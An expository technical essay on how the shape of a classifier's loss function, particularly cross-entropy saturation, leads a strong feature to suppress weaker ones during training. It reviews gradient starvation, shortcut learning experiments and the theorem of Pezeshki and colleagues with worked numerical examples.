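# How the shape of the loss function decides which features a classifier stops learning

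## What does it mean for one feature to suppress another?

Neural network classifiers often rely on one property of their input and make little use of others that predict the answer just as well. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites the example of networks that were meant to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital instead of signs of the disease. Such a network fails where the tokens differ. One explanation concerns the loss function, the formula that scores a network's errors during training. Once the easy property makes the predictions confident, the loss leaves almost no error from which the network could learn anything else.

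In the simplest case, there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier computes a single number f(x), the logit, from each input x. The logit's sign gives the predicted class, and its size gives the confidence. (A classifier for more classes has one logit per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.) The margin of an example is its correct label times its logit, m = y·f(x), so it is positive when the classifier is right and large when the classifier is both right and confident. A loss ℓ(m) assigns each margin a penalty. Cross-entropy, the standard choice, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. It falls towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it.

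Training adds up the losses of all the examples and moves the parameters θ, in small steps, in the direction that lowers the sum fastest. This is gradient descent, and each step is a sum of pushes from individual examples:

change in θ ∝ Σᵢ g(mᵢ) · yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), where g(m) = −ℓ′(m)

The term yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) is the direction that would raise the margin of example i, and the gradient weight g(mᵢ) scales the example's contribution to the gradient. Under cross-entropy, this weight equals the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong class. It falls from one half when the classifier is undecided to about 0.007 when the margin reaches 5, and this decline towards zero is called saturation.

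Suppose the logit is a weighted sum of two features, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both of which predict the label. Gradient descent changes w₂ in proportion to Σᵢ g(mᵢ) yᵢ xᵢ₂, which depends on w₁ only through the margins mᵢ. So in this model, one feature can affect how the other is learned only by changing the gradient weights g(mᵢ). If g were constant, w₂ would grow at the same rate whatever the value of w₁. In a deep network, features also share hidden units and can interfere with each other there.

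The dominant feature is the one a network learns first and most strongly. A secondary feature also predicts the label, but the network learns it less or not at all. A shortcut feature, like the hospital tokens, predicts the label only in the training data, while a core feature predicts it everywhere. Some researchers use "feature" to mean a part of the input and others to mean a direction in the space of functions the network can compute, so a result about one kind may not hold for the other.

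### Learned later, smaller share, or absent

"Suppressed" can mean that the network learns the secondary feature later than the dominant one, though it may catch up. It can mean that the secondary feature ends up with a smaller share of the prediction than it would have had without the dominant feature. Or it can mean that the secondary feature is absent from the final model. People easily confuse these senses, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another, so later sections specify which sense applies.

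The best-known claim that a suppressed feature is absent comes from Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They made images by stacking a handwritten 0 with a car, or a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. After training, they scrambled one half of each test image by replacing it with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that it no longer carried any information about the label. When they scrambled the digits, the networks did no better than chance. When they scrambled the vehicles, accuracy did not change and the logits hardly moved, which indicated that the output depended on the digit alone.

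That experiment tests only the network's output, and a network can represent a feature internally without using it in its output. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with similar stacked images, then fitted a new linear classifier to the network's last internal layer, using data in which the two halves disagreed as often as they agreed. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the model handles worst. When the top digit predicted the label perfectly, the original networks scored 0%, but the new classifier identified the lower half with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. When the lower half was a vehicle, accuracy was high only if the digit predicted the label in at most 99% of training images. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes this exception,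 reporting that networks generally do learn the vehicle half, if one looks only at the top-ranked components of what they have learned.

An experiment with photographs shows an even larger gap between how much a feature influences a network's decisions and how well the network has learned it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to tell landbirds from waterbirds on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test pictures with mixed backgrounds but 94% on birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The first network could therefore recognize the birds well, but the background had more influence on its decisions. It started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so it may have learned many of the bird features before the background could interfere.

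The order in which a network learns two features does not fully determine how much it ends up relying on each. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network learned the harder of two features to convergence before training on the easy one began. The head start narrowed the gap somewhat, but the easy feature still accounted for most of the variation in the network's internal representation. Networks can also learn a shortcut first and then rely on it less as they learn the core feature. *Complexity Matters* (2024) describes this happening when the shortcut is only weakly correlated with the label; when the correlation is stronger, the networks keep relying on the shortcut.

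### Where the idea came from

Psychologists knew a version of this effect before deep learning, from Leon Kamin's work on what they call blocking. Suppose an animal has learned that a light announces food. If the light and a tone are then presented together, again followed by food, the animal will afterwards hardly respond to the tone alone. The usual explanation, the Rescorla–Wagner model, is that learning depends on the difference between what happens and what all the cues together predict. Because the light already predicts the food, there is no error left from which to learn about the tone. As *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (2020) notes, this learning rule is effectively identical to the one Widrow and Hoff proposed for artificial neurons in 1960. Their rule is gradient descent on squared error, so this kind of competition does not require cross-entropy.

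*Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning* (Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum, 2006) describes strong features that "swamp" many weaker ones. Its example comes from Dean Pomerleau, who in the 1990s trained a network to steer a vehicle along a dirt road. The network drove well in one direction but swerved about in the other, because it had learned to steer by a ditch that was always on the right during training and had not learned to follow the faint edges of the road.

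Sutton and colleagues reproduced the effect with logistic regression, a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss. Ten weak variables jointly determined the probability of the label, and an eleventh was a multiple α of their sum plus a little noise. The larger α was, the more accuracy the classifier lost when the eleventh variable was missing at test time, although the ten weak ones still held the same information. Saturation may have little to do with this result, because training also penalized large weights. If the penalty was the usual one on squared weights, it is 10 when the classifier gives each weak variable a weight of 1, but 1/α² when it gives the strong variable a weight of 1/α and ignores the rest, which yields nearly the same predictions. The penalty alone would then favour the strong variable, regardless of how the loss treated confident examples.

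The name "gradient starvation" came later, from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They studied how a frequent feature suppresses a rarer one. In their model, a small network trains with cross-entropy on a class whose examples all contain one feature, while only a fraction λ also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Under some assumptions about the starting weights, they proved that an input with only the rare feature then has a logit of at most λ·log((1 − δ)/δ), which is λ times the logit for the common feature alone. If one example in ten contains the rare feature and training runs to 99.99% confidence, the network gives an input with only that feature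 a probability of at most 72%. At one example in a hundred, the maximum is 52%, barely above chance.

The bound depends less on the loss than the name suggests. The common feature receives gradient from every example and the rare one from only a fraction λ of them, so a loss with a constant gradient weight would also hold the two to the ratio λ. Saturation increases the imbalance, because the examples that contain both features have the largest margins and their gradient weights fade first, but the theorem does not quantify this increase.

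Tachet des Combes and colleagues also compared how fast the logit grows under cross-entropy and under the hinge loss, which falls linearly until the margin reaches 1 and is zero after that. Under the hinge loss, the logit grows exponentially with training time and stops at 1, whereas under cross-entropy it eventually grows only about as fast as the logarithm of time. They did not run the two-feature problem with the hinge loss, and there is no reason to expect that it would help the rare feature, because its gradient weight is constant up to margin 1. The rare feature would still trail by the factor λ when the examples with both features reached that margin.

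They darkened all the cats and brightened all the dogs in a set of photographs, then trained a standard image network on the result. It classified altered test images perfectly but unaltered ones with 43.2% accuracy, worse than guessing. They concluded that brightness, as the most frequent feature, had starved all the others. The network plainly relied on brightness, but brightness is also a far simpler cue than ear shape, so the experiment does not show that frequency was the reason. They tested only the output, so the experiment also does not show whether the network had learned anything about ears.

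Later papers use the term "gradient starvation" in other settings. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) applies it to models that combine several kinds of input, such as text and images, where the stronger kind quickly reduces the shared loss and the gradient reaching the weaker one shrinks. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies it to language models that spend their training on common, easy words before they have learned the rare and informative ones. Some recent reinforcement-learning papers, including *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), use it for a different problem, in which all the sampled answers in a group get the same reward and so produce no update.

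### Two moons and two readings

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) tied starvation to confidence. It opens with a network of 500 hidden units that learns, under cross-entropy, to separate two classes of points shaped like interlocking crescents, a standard test set known as "two moons". In one arrangement, no straight line can divide the classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that follows the crescents, using both horizontal and vertical position. Shifting the points slightly lets a straight line just fit between the classes, with a gap of 0.1. The network then learns an almost straight boundary that passes very close to the points. It separates the classes by horizontal position and ignores vertical position.

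Pezeshki and colleagues averaged the boundaries over ten runs of 10,000 steps each. The curve did not return when they added weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random units during training) or batch normalization (rescaling the signals between layers), or when they replaced plain gradient descent with the optimizer Adam. Longer training, other network architectures and other coordinate systems did not restore it either.

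Their explanation is the same as for the linear model above. Horizontal position is quick to learn, and after the shift it is enough to classify every point correctly. As all the margins grow, all the gradient weights shrink, leaving little signal for learning the vertical feature. Before the shift, any straight boundary left some points misclassified. Those points kept their gradient weight, and only a curved boundary could classify them correctly.

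The example is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the two arrangements differ in their data, not their loss. A training method that finds the simplest boundary that fits the points would also draw a curve in one case and a line in the other. Pezeshki and colleagues give both accounts. In the paper, they attribute the effect to cross-entropy. On a web page of the same title, *Gradient Starvation*, they write that gradient descent "updates parameters predominantly in directions that only capture these dominant features", which could be true under any loss, and later attribute the effect to over-confidence.

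One explanation for suppression is that gradient descent favors strong features under any loss, because they produce larger updates from the start and fit the data before weaker features are learned. Another is saturation, in which the confident predictions encouraged by cross-entropy stop the secondary feature from being learned. An experiment can distinguish between these by holding the data, network and optimizer fixed and changing only the loss, to one whose gradient weight fades more slowly or one that penalizes excessive confidence. The secondary feature should be learned much better if saturation is the main cause, but little should change if gradient descent favors strong features under any loss.

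Suppression can be partial. Any loss whose slope varies with the margin lets one feature affect another, as blocking suggests for squared error. A weight penalty like the one in Sutton and colleagues' experiment can also favour a strong feature, even without saturation.

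## How much gradient does each loss leave on an example already classified correctly?

To interpret an experiment that changes only the loss, one has to know what the change does to each update. In a linear classifier, f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, the push on each weight has the form already given for two features:

−∂L/∂wⱼ = Σᵢ g(mᵢ) sᵢⱼ

where L is the total loss and sᵢⱼ = yᵢxᵢⱼ is the signed value of feature j on example i, which is positive when the feature points to the correct class.

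The loss affects this sum only through g(mᵢ), which is the same for every feature of an example. So a loss of this kind can favour some examples over others, but not one feature over another within the same example.

### The weights side by side

The table gives the gradient weight of each loss at five margins. For labels of ±1, the squared loss ½(1 − m)² is half the squared difference between the logit and the label.

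| Loss | Gradient weight g(m) | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e^(−m) | e^(−m) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Logistic (two-class cross-entropy), log(1 + e^(−m)) | 1/(1 + e^m) | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | 1 below margin 1, 0 above | 1 | jumps from 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared, ½(1 − m)² | 1 − m | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −9 |
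| Power tail, m^(−a), with a = 1 | m^(−2) | – | 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Power tail, m^(−a), with a = 2 | 2m^(−3) | – | 2 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

The power tail m^(−a) has gradient weight a·m^(−(a+1)). The tail goes to infinity as the margin m approaches zero, so a usable loss needs a different formula for small margins. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) uses the power tail only for margins above a threshold. Below it, the loss is a logistic, exponential or linear piece, chosen so that the whole curve is smooth, convex and decreasing.

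Exponential and logistic loss give examples nearly identical weights from margin 5 upwards. They differ on badly misclassified examples. At margin −5, the exponential weight is 148, while the logistic weight is 0.99 and can never exceed 1. The hinge loss has zero gradient once every margin exceeds 1. Nacson, Lee and colleagues point out in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2019) that gradient descent then typically ends at a solution that depends on where it started. Squared loss has a negative weight beyond margin 1, so it pulls the margins of confident examples back towards 1.

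Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies its whole row, and a smaller learning rate undoes this, so the important difference between losses is how steeply their rows fall from left to right. The exponential weight shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit of margin. The power tail's weight shrinks more slowly than the exponential only beyond margin a + 1. With a = 2, the power tail's weight falls 125-fold between margins 1 and 5, while the exponential falls 55-fold. Between margins 5 and 10, the power tail's weight falls 8-fold and the exponential falls 148-fold. A heavy tail therefore preserves more of the gradient on very confident examples, but not necessarily on moderately confident ones.

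The comparison also changes if we look at losses instead of margins. Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, classify losses by how large the gradient can be at a given loss value. The gradient weight equals the loss value for the exponential loss and never exceeds it for the logistic loss. For a power tail, the weight is a·ℓ^(1+1/a), which is much smaller than ℓ when ℓ is small. An example with a loss of 0.01 has a margin of 4.6 and a gradient weight of 0.01 under the exponential loss, but a margin of 100 and a weight of 0.0001 under the power tail with a = 1. Two runs stopped at the same training loss can therefore be at very different stages of training.

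In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues write softmax cross-entropy for more than two classes as −Σₖ tₖzₖ + log Σₖ e^(zₖ). Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the target tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The slope of the loss in zₖ is pₖ − tₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. Each example therefore pushes the correct logit up by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class, and pushes every wrong logit down by that class's own probability. With two classes, 1 − p is the logistic weight in the table if m is the difference between the two logits.

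Saturation depends on the probability p of the correct class, so it requires a larger logit lead when there are more classes. If the correct logit exceeds K − 1 equal wrong logits by m, the gradient weight is 1 − p = (K − 1)/(K − 1 + e^m). With two classes, a lead of 5 reduces the weight to 0.0067. With 1,000 classes, the same lead leaves a weight of 0.87, and reaching 0.0067 takes a lead of about 11.9. *Noisy Softmax* (2017) calls the vanishing of gradient from individual confident examples "early individual saturation" and argues that it happens too soon for the network to reach a good solution.

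### If all margins are equal, the loss sets only speed and stopping point

Suppose that every example has the same margin m. The gradient weight is then the same for all of them and moves outside the sum:

change in θ ∝ g(m) · Σᵢ yᵢ∇f(xᵢ)

The remaining sum does not depend on the loss. It sets the direction of the step, and a positive g(m) affects only the step's length. If the margins stay equal throughout training and the steps are small, training follows the same path through parameter space for every loss with positive g.

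*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves the general result behind this. For gradient descent with infinitely small steps, multiplying the whole gradient by a positive number that varies over time changes how fast the parameters move but not the path they follow. Conclusions about the path, but not about rates, therefore carry over between the original and rescaled gradients. A run may also cover only part of the path. Hinge and squared loss, for instance, stop at margin 1, and squared loss moves a model already past margin 1 back along the same path.

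Suppose every training example has signed features (2, 1), so that both features always point to the correct class but the first is twice as strong. A linear model that starts at zero always moves in the direction (2, 1). Its weights are therefore (2s, s) for some growing number s, and the two features contribute 4s and s to the margin. This ratio is 4:1 whatever the loss, because a feature's strength scales both its gradient and its contribution to the output. At margin 1, the contributions are 0.8 and 0.2, and at margin 10 they are 8 and 2.

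However, the speed at which the margin grows differs enormously between losses. With a learning rate of 1 and the loss averaged over the examples, the margin grows at the rate 5g(m). Going from margin 1 to margin 10 takes about 4,405 units of time under exponential loss, 67 under the power tail with a = 1, and 1.8 under a loss with a constant weight of 1. If the models were compared after 67 units, the secondary feature would look starved under cross-entropy, but its share of the margin would be exactly the same.

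The linear model keeps the shares fixed, which real networks need not do. A slightly richer model is f = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂, in which each input passes through two equal weights in succession. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, study a version of this model under the name "diagonal linear network". On the same data, the parameters change at the rates

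u₁′ = 4g(m)u₁ and u₂′ = 2g(m)u₂

Each parameter grows in proportion to its own size, so an early lead compounds. If both start at 0.1, dividing one equation by the other gives u₁ = 10u₂² at every moment, whatever the value of g. The parameters contribute 2u₁² and u₂² to the margin.

| Margin | Dominant feature | Secondary feature | Secondary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (start) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 33% |
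| 1 (squared loss stops) | 0.93 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 5 | 4.84 | 0.16 | 3% |
| 10 | 9.78 | 0.22 | 2% |

The secondary feature keeps growing while its share shrinks. A model trained with squared loss would end with a secondary share of 7%. One trained with cross-entropy to margin 10 would end with 2%, though its secondary feature would be three times larger in absolute terms. Cross-entropy stopped at margin 1 gives the same model as squared loss, so the difference in share isn't evidence that squared loss protects the weaker feature.

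In this model, the starting size of the parameters matters a lot. Moroshko and colleagues add a second set of parameters whose squares are subtracted, so the output starts at zero however large the parameters are. If all parameters in that version start at 1, the secondary share on the (2, 1) data begins at 20%, as in the linear model, and is still 16% at margin 10. It falls to 2% only when the margin reaches roughly 1,000, where the exponential loss is about 10^(−430). This fits Moroshko and colleagues' warning that some limits of gradient descent appear only at "ridiculous training accuracies".

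The same-path argument fails with weight decay, because the loss does not scale the penalty's gradient. Adding a small penalty (c/2)(u₁² + u₂²) changes the growth rates of u₁ and u₂ to 4g − c and 2g − c. Training settles where g = c/4, but the secondary parameter u₂ still shrinks there at the rate c/2, so it eventually vanishes. This complete suppression happens under both squared loss and cross-entropy, so changing the loss would not prevent it.

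### When margins differ

Under plain gradient descent, the loss changes how features are treated relative to each other only when margins differ between examples or when training stops at different points. Optimizers that rescale each parameter separately can change the 4:1 split themselves. Real datasets produce different margins, often early in training. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse data with a shortcut that agrees with the label on a majority of examples and disagrees on a minority. In a simplified model of a wide network, they prove that if the shortcut is strong and common enough, early in training there is a period when the expected margin is positive on the majority and negative on the minority. Under cross-entropy, the gradient weight at those margins is below one half for the majority and above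 one half for the minority.

Waterbirds is a set of photographs in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. In a network trained on it, the logits for landbirds on land converged much faster from the background alone than from the bird alone. The background shortcut therefore largely determines which examples the network classifies confidently first.

The effect on a secondary feature depends on which examples contain it. For example, a linear model with two features of equal strength can be trained from zero on either of two datasets until the weight of the dominant feature reaches 9.21, which corresponds to 99.99% confidence. In the first dataset, every example contains the dominant feature and one in ten also contains the secondary one, much as in the theorem by Tachet des Combes and colleagues. In the second, nine in ten examples contain only the dominant feature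 and the rest contain only the secondary one.

| Where the secondary feature occurs | Its final weight if g is constant | Its final weight under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| On confident examples, alongside the dominant feature | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| On hard examples, without the dominant feature | 1.02 | 7.01 |

In the first dataset, saturation reduces the secondary feature's weight by about a quarter, on top of the tenfold gap that its rarity alone would cause. In the second dataset, the model becomes confident on the common examples and their gradient shrinks, while the rare examples keep their gradient until the model has also learned the secondary feature. Saturation raises that feature's weight almost sevenfold in this case. Saturation therefore reduces the weight of features that occur in confidently classified examples and increases the weight of those that occur in hard ones.

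With an exponential tail, this preference grows stronger as training continues, because the ratio of two examples' gradient weights depends on the difference between their margins. Margins of 5 and 10 give a ratio of 148, and doubling both margins raises it to about 22,000. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that only the examples with the smallest margins still contribute to the gradient late in training. With a power tail, the ratio of the weights depends on the ratio of the margins, so if a = 1 it is 4 both before and after the doubling.

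In *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) trained linear classifiers on a small dataset with one cluster of negative points and two of positive points, using the exponential loss and the power tails (1 + m)^(−1) and (1 + m)^(−2). The three classifiers moved in different directions because one of the positive clusters kept influencing the two trained with power tails. Such a difference cannot occur when all margins are equal. Where these paths end also depends on the tail.

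Many secondary features, including core features, occur both on the majority of examples, where the shortcut agrees with the label, and on the minority, where it does not. Suppose the shortcut agrees on a fraction λ of the examples and the model has so far learned only the shortcut. Training with cross-entropy then settles where the model gives the wrong class a probability of 1 − λ on the majority and λ on the minority. For a core feature with a signed value of 1 everywhere, each group contributes λ(1 − λ) to the average gradient, for a total of 2λ(1 − λ). Before the model learned the shortcut, the total was one half. The core feature therefore keeps a fraction 4λ(1 − λ) of its initial gradient, which is 36% when λ = 0.9, 4% when λ = 0.99 and zero when the shortcut is perfect.

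The experiments in *Complexity Matters* partly fit this calculation. Small networks trained on an endless supply of fresh examples eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at λ = 0.99, so the shortcut delayed learning without preventing it. But the delay changed little up to some threshold and then rose sharply, while the formula suggests a smoother change. *Complexity Matters* proposes two reasons, neither of which is about saturation alone: the shortcut's gradient exceeds the core feature's only above a certain correlation, and strongly correlated shortcuts are hard to unlearn.

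A large gradient on the hard examples also doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the core feature from them. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input was a core feature that perfectly predicted the label, another was a shortcut ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The model classified all the training examples correctly, including the hard ones where the shortcut was wrong, but its accuracy on new hard examples was only about 30%. It had fitted the hard training examples by combining noise values that happened to match their labels. Saturation had concentrated the gradient on these examples, but their noise received the same gradient weight as the core feature.

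## Why does cross-entropy let a strong feature hold back a weaker one?

*Gradient Starvation* presents a theorem about wide neural networks trained with cross-entropy. The theorem addresses how a network's final use of one feature would change if another feature were stronger, not how that use develops during training.

### What counts as a feature

Pezeshki and colleagues first replace the network with a linear model. The parameters of a very wide network hardly move during training, so its logits are almost linear in the change in the parameters. Let θ be that change, and let φᵢ be the gradient of example i's logit with respect to all the parameters at the start of training. Leaving out the initial output, the logit is then f(xᵢ) = φᵢ·θ. In this setting, called the neural tangent kernel regime, the network is a linear classifier with one input per parameter. It can reweight the features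 it started with but cannot form new ones. The networks in their experiments do form new features, so the experiments do not test the derivation directly.

The next step stacks the vectors yᵢφᵢ, one row per example, into a matrix and applies the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix as U S Vᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular to each other, and so are those of V. S is diagonal. Each factor has a meaning here:

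- Column j of V is a direction in parameter space. This direction is what the theory calls feature j.
- The singular value sⱼ is the feature's strength.
- The entry Uᵢⱼ is the amount of feature j in example i. It is positive if the feature points to the correct class there.

The network's response to feature j is zⱼ = sⱼ(vⱼ·θ), where vⱼ is column j of V. Each margin is a weighted sum of these responses, mᵢ = Σⱼ Uᵢⱼzⱼ.

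Training minimizes cross-entropy plus weight decay:

L = Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (c/2)‖θ‖²

The argument needs weight decay because, if a linear model can separate the classes, cross-entropy alone has no finite minimum, and there would be no end points to compare. Weight decay also favours strong features, as in Sutton and colleagues' experiment. The smallest θ that produces given responses zⱼ has squared length Σⱼ zⱼ²/sⱼ², so the same response adds less to the penalty when sⱼ is larger.

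If z₂* is the response to feature 2 at the minimum of L, then feature 1 starves feature 2 when

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

In words, strengthening feature 1 while keeping U and s₂ fixed lowers the network's final response to feature 2. This definition concerns the absolute size of the response, so a feature is not starved just because its share shrinks while its response keeps growing, as in the diagonal linear network above.

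Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, roughly followed this definition by weakening a dominant feature and looking at what the network used instead. Networks that classified photographs of ground surfaces relied mostly on slow variations in brightness and colour, such as shading. Removing the slowest-varying component from all training and test images raised average accuracy from 69% to 76%, although the images held less information. Across the texture tasks, the networks relied more on fine detail after the change. So a strong feature can hold back more useful ones. But the experiment changed only the data, and a loss that never saturates might have given the same result.

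### One variable for each example

The minimum of L has no closed formula, so Pezeshki and colleagues rewrite the problem with one variable αᵢ per example. The rewriting uses the fact that a convex curve lies above all its tangent lines and touches each of them. For cross-entropy this gives

log(1 + e^(−m)) = the maximum over α between 0 and 1 of H(α) − αm

where H(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α) is the entropy of a coin with bias α. Each α picks out the tangent line with slope −α. The maximum is at the line that touches the curve at m, so there α = 1/(1 + e^m). This is the gradient weight g(m). At the solution, αᵢ is therefore the push that example i still exerts on the parameters.

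With the weights αᵢ held fixed, the best parameters are a weighted sum of the examples, θ = (1/c) Σᵢ αᵢyᵢφᵢ. Substituting this back leaves a problem in α alone, called the dual: maximize

Σᵢ H(αᵢ) − (1/2c) αᵀQα, with Q = U S² Uᵀ

The entry Qᵢₖ = yᵢyₖ(φᵢ·φₖ) measures how far a push on example k raises the margin of example i. At the maximum, every example satisfies

log((1 − αᵢ)/αᵢ) = (1/c) Σₖ Qᵢₖαₖ

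The left side is the margin at which the gradient weight equals αᵢ. The right side is the margin on example i produced by the gradient contributions from all the examples. Q is diagonal when all features are equally strong, or when each feature occurs in only one example. In that case, each example's gradient weight is independent of the others. Otherwise, the off-diagonal entries of Q make an example's gradient weight depend on what the network has learned from the other examples.

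The responses follow from the weights:

zⱼ* = (sⱼ²/c) Σᵢ Uᵢⱼαᵢ

A secondary feature's response is therefore proportional to its squared strength times the gradient remaining on the examples that contain it. A dominant feature can change this response only by changing the weights αᵢ.

### Theorem 2 and the reason for its sign

Theorem 2 treats the smallest case with coupling, two examples and two features. Example 1 consists almost entirely of feature 1, and example 2 almost entirely of feature 2:

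| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | √(1 − δ²) | −δ |
| Example 2 | δ | √(1 − δ²) |

The off-diagonal entry of Q is then δ√(1 − δ²)(s₁² − s₂²). By the theorem, z₂* decreases as s₁² increases (dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0) if the network is in the linear regime, the loss is cross-entropy with weight decay, the coupling δ is small and positive, and s₁² > s₂². The proof also assumes that c is much smaller than the squared strengths, so the gradient weights are close to zero and satisfy a simpler equation.

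Strengthening feature 1 has two opposite effects on feature 2. Feature 1 also occurs in example 2, where it points to the correct class, so strengthening it raises that example's margin and lowers its gradient weight. This holds feature 2 back, because most of the push to strengthen it comes from example 2. But feature 2 points slightly to the wrong class in example 1, so example 1 pushes against it. This opposing push weakens as the classifier becomes more confident on example 1, which helps feature 2.

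The balance depends on the shape of the loss. To first order in δ, and without the approximation for small gradient weights, the derivative is a positive factor times

−δ · (1/|g′(m₁)| − 1/|g′(m₂)|)

where g′ is the slope of the gradient weight. Under cross-entropy, |g′(m)| = α(1 − α), which shrinks as an example becomes confident. Example 1 has the stronger feature and so the larger margin, which makes the bracket positive and the derivative negative. On the flat part of the curve, a large rise in margin brings only a small fall in gradient weight. Feature 1 therefore adds a lot to the margin of example 2 while the opposing push from example 1 hardly changes. For squared loss the slope is constant and the two effects cancel. In this setting, then, saturation really is what produces the starvation.

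A numerical example in *Gradient Starvation* uses much stronger coupling, with entries 0.8 and 0.6 in place of √(1 − δ²) and δ. The secondary feature has strength 2, and the dominant one varies from 2 to 6. With c = 0.1, the minimum of L is as follows:

| s₁ | Gradient weight, example 1 | Gradient weight, example 2 | Dominant response z₁* | Secondary response z₂* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 3.71 | 0.53 |
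| 4 | 0.019 | 0.029 | 5.25 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 6.23 | 0.36 |

Tripling the dominant feature's strength reduces the secondary feature's response by about a third. When the coupling is small, as the theorem requires, the reduction is slight. With δ = 0.1 and the same strengths, z₂* falls only from 2.37 to 2.29, or about 3%. Theorem 2 gives the direction of the effect but no lower limit on its size, so it can't by itself explain why a network would ignore a feature entirely.

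If δ is negative, feature 1 points to the wrong class in example 2. Strengthening feature 1 then makes example 2 harder to classify, and the network needs more of feature 2 to compensate. With δ = −0.1, z₂* rises from 2.90 to 2.94. The hard examples of the previous section follow the same pattern. A shortcut that fails on a minority of examples creates both kinds of coupling, and Theorem 2 does not determine which is stronger. Pezeshki and colleagues write that the same reasoning extends to pairs of features in higher dimensions, but they prove only the two-feature case.

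Suppression in the numerical example also depends on the strength of weight decay, c. At s₁ = 2 the secondary response is 14% of the dominant one for any c. At s₁ = 6 it is 6% when c = 0.1 and 9% when c is one millionth, and it approaches 14% as c goes to zero. The share recovers because both responses grow without limit as the penalty weakens, while the amount the secondary one loses stays bounded. If s₁ were above about 6.1, some loss of share would remain even in the limit. This limit matters for networks trained without weight decay. For linear classifiers, Ji, Dudík and colleagues proved that gradient descent follows the direction of the regularized minima as their penalty shrinks, so the limit of small c is the relevant one for long training.

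### Mathematical features and the cues people name

The features in this theory are singular vectors, which may not match anything a person would recognize. In the dataset from the previous section where every example has signed features (2, 1), all rows of the matrix are identical, so only one singular vector has non-zero strength, and it points along (2, 1). The theory therefore treats the two cues as one feature, and its definition doesn't cover whether the stronger cue starves the weaker one.

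The same problem arises for redundant cues in general. Because the columns of U are perpendicular, if one feature points to the correct class in every example, any other feature must point to the wrong class in some of them. This is why feature 2 in Theorem 2 has the entry −δ in example 1. But in the standard picture of a shortcut, both cues are right every time, like the digit and the vehicle in Shah and colleagues' stacked images. The theory has to represent such a pair as some mixture, for example with one feature for what the cues have in common and another for how they differ.

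*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) makes the related criticism that definitions based on the tangent kernel are mathematically precise but have limited interpretability. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025), however, proposes that the kernel's leading directions may track features that people can interpret, as an empirical conjecture outside existing theory. This conjecture concerns the kernel of a trained network, while *Gradient Starvation* uses the kernel at the start of training, so the conjecture could be correct without the starting directions corresponding to digits or backgrounds.

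### A simple task outside the theorem

Puli and colleagues tested the assumptions behind Theorem 2 on their linear task, which has a large shortcut, a small core feature and 298 noise inputs. The proof relies on Lemma 1, which approximates the solution when U is close to the identity matrix. Each example then has a feature that almost no other example shares, and different examples have nearly perpendicular gradients φᵢ. For a linear model, φᵢ is the input xᵢ. If two examples have the same label and the same shortcut value, the shortcut adds 100 to their inner product, the core feature adds 1 and the noise adds a random amount. The total exceeds 101 in about half of such pairs, and Puli and colleagues conclude that the assumption fails.

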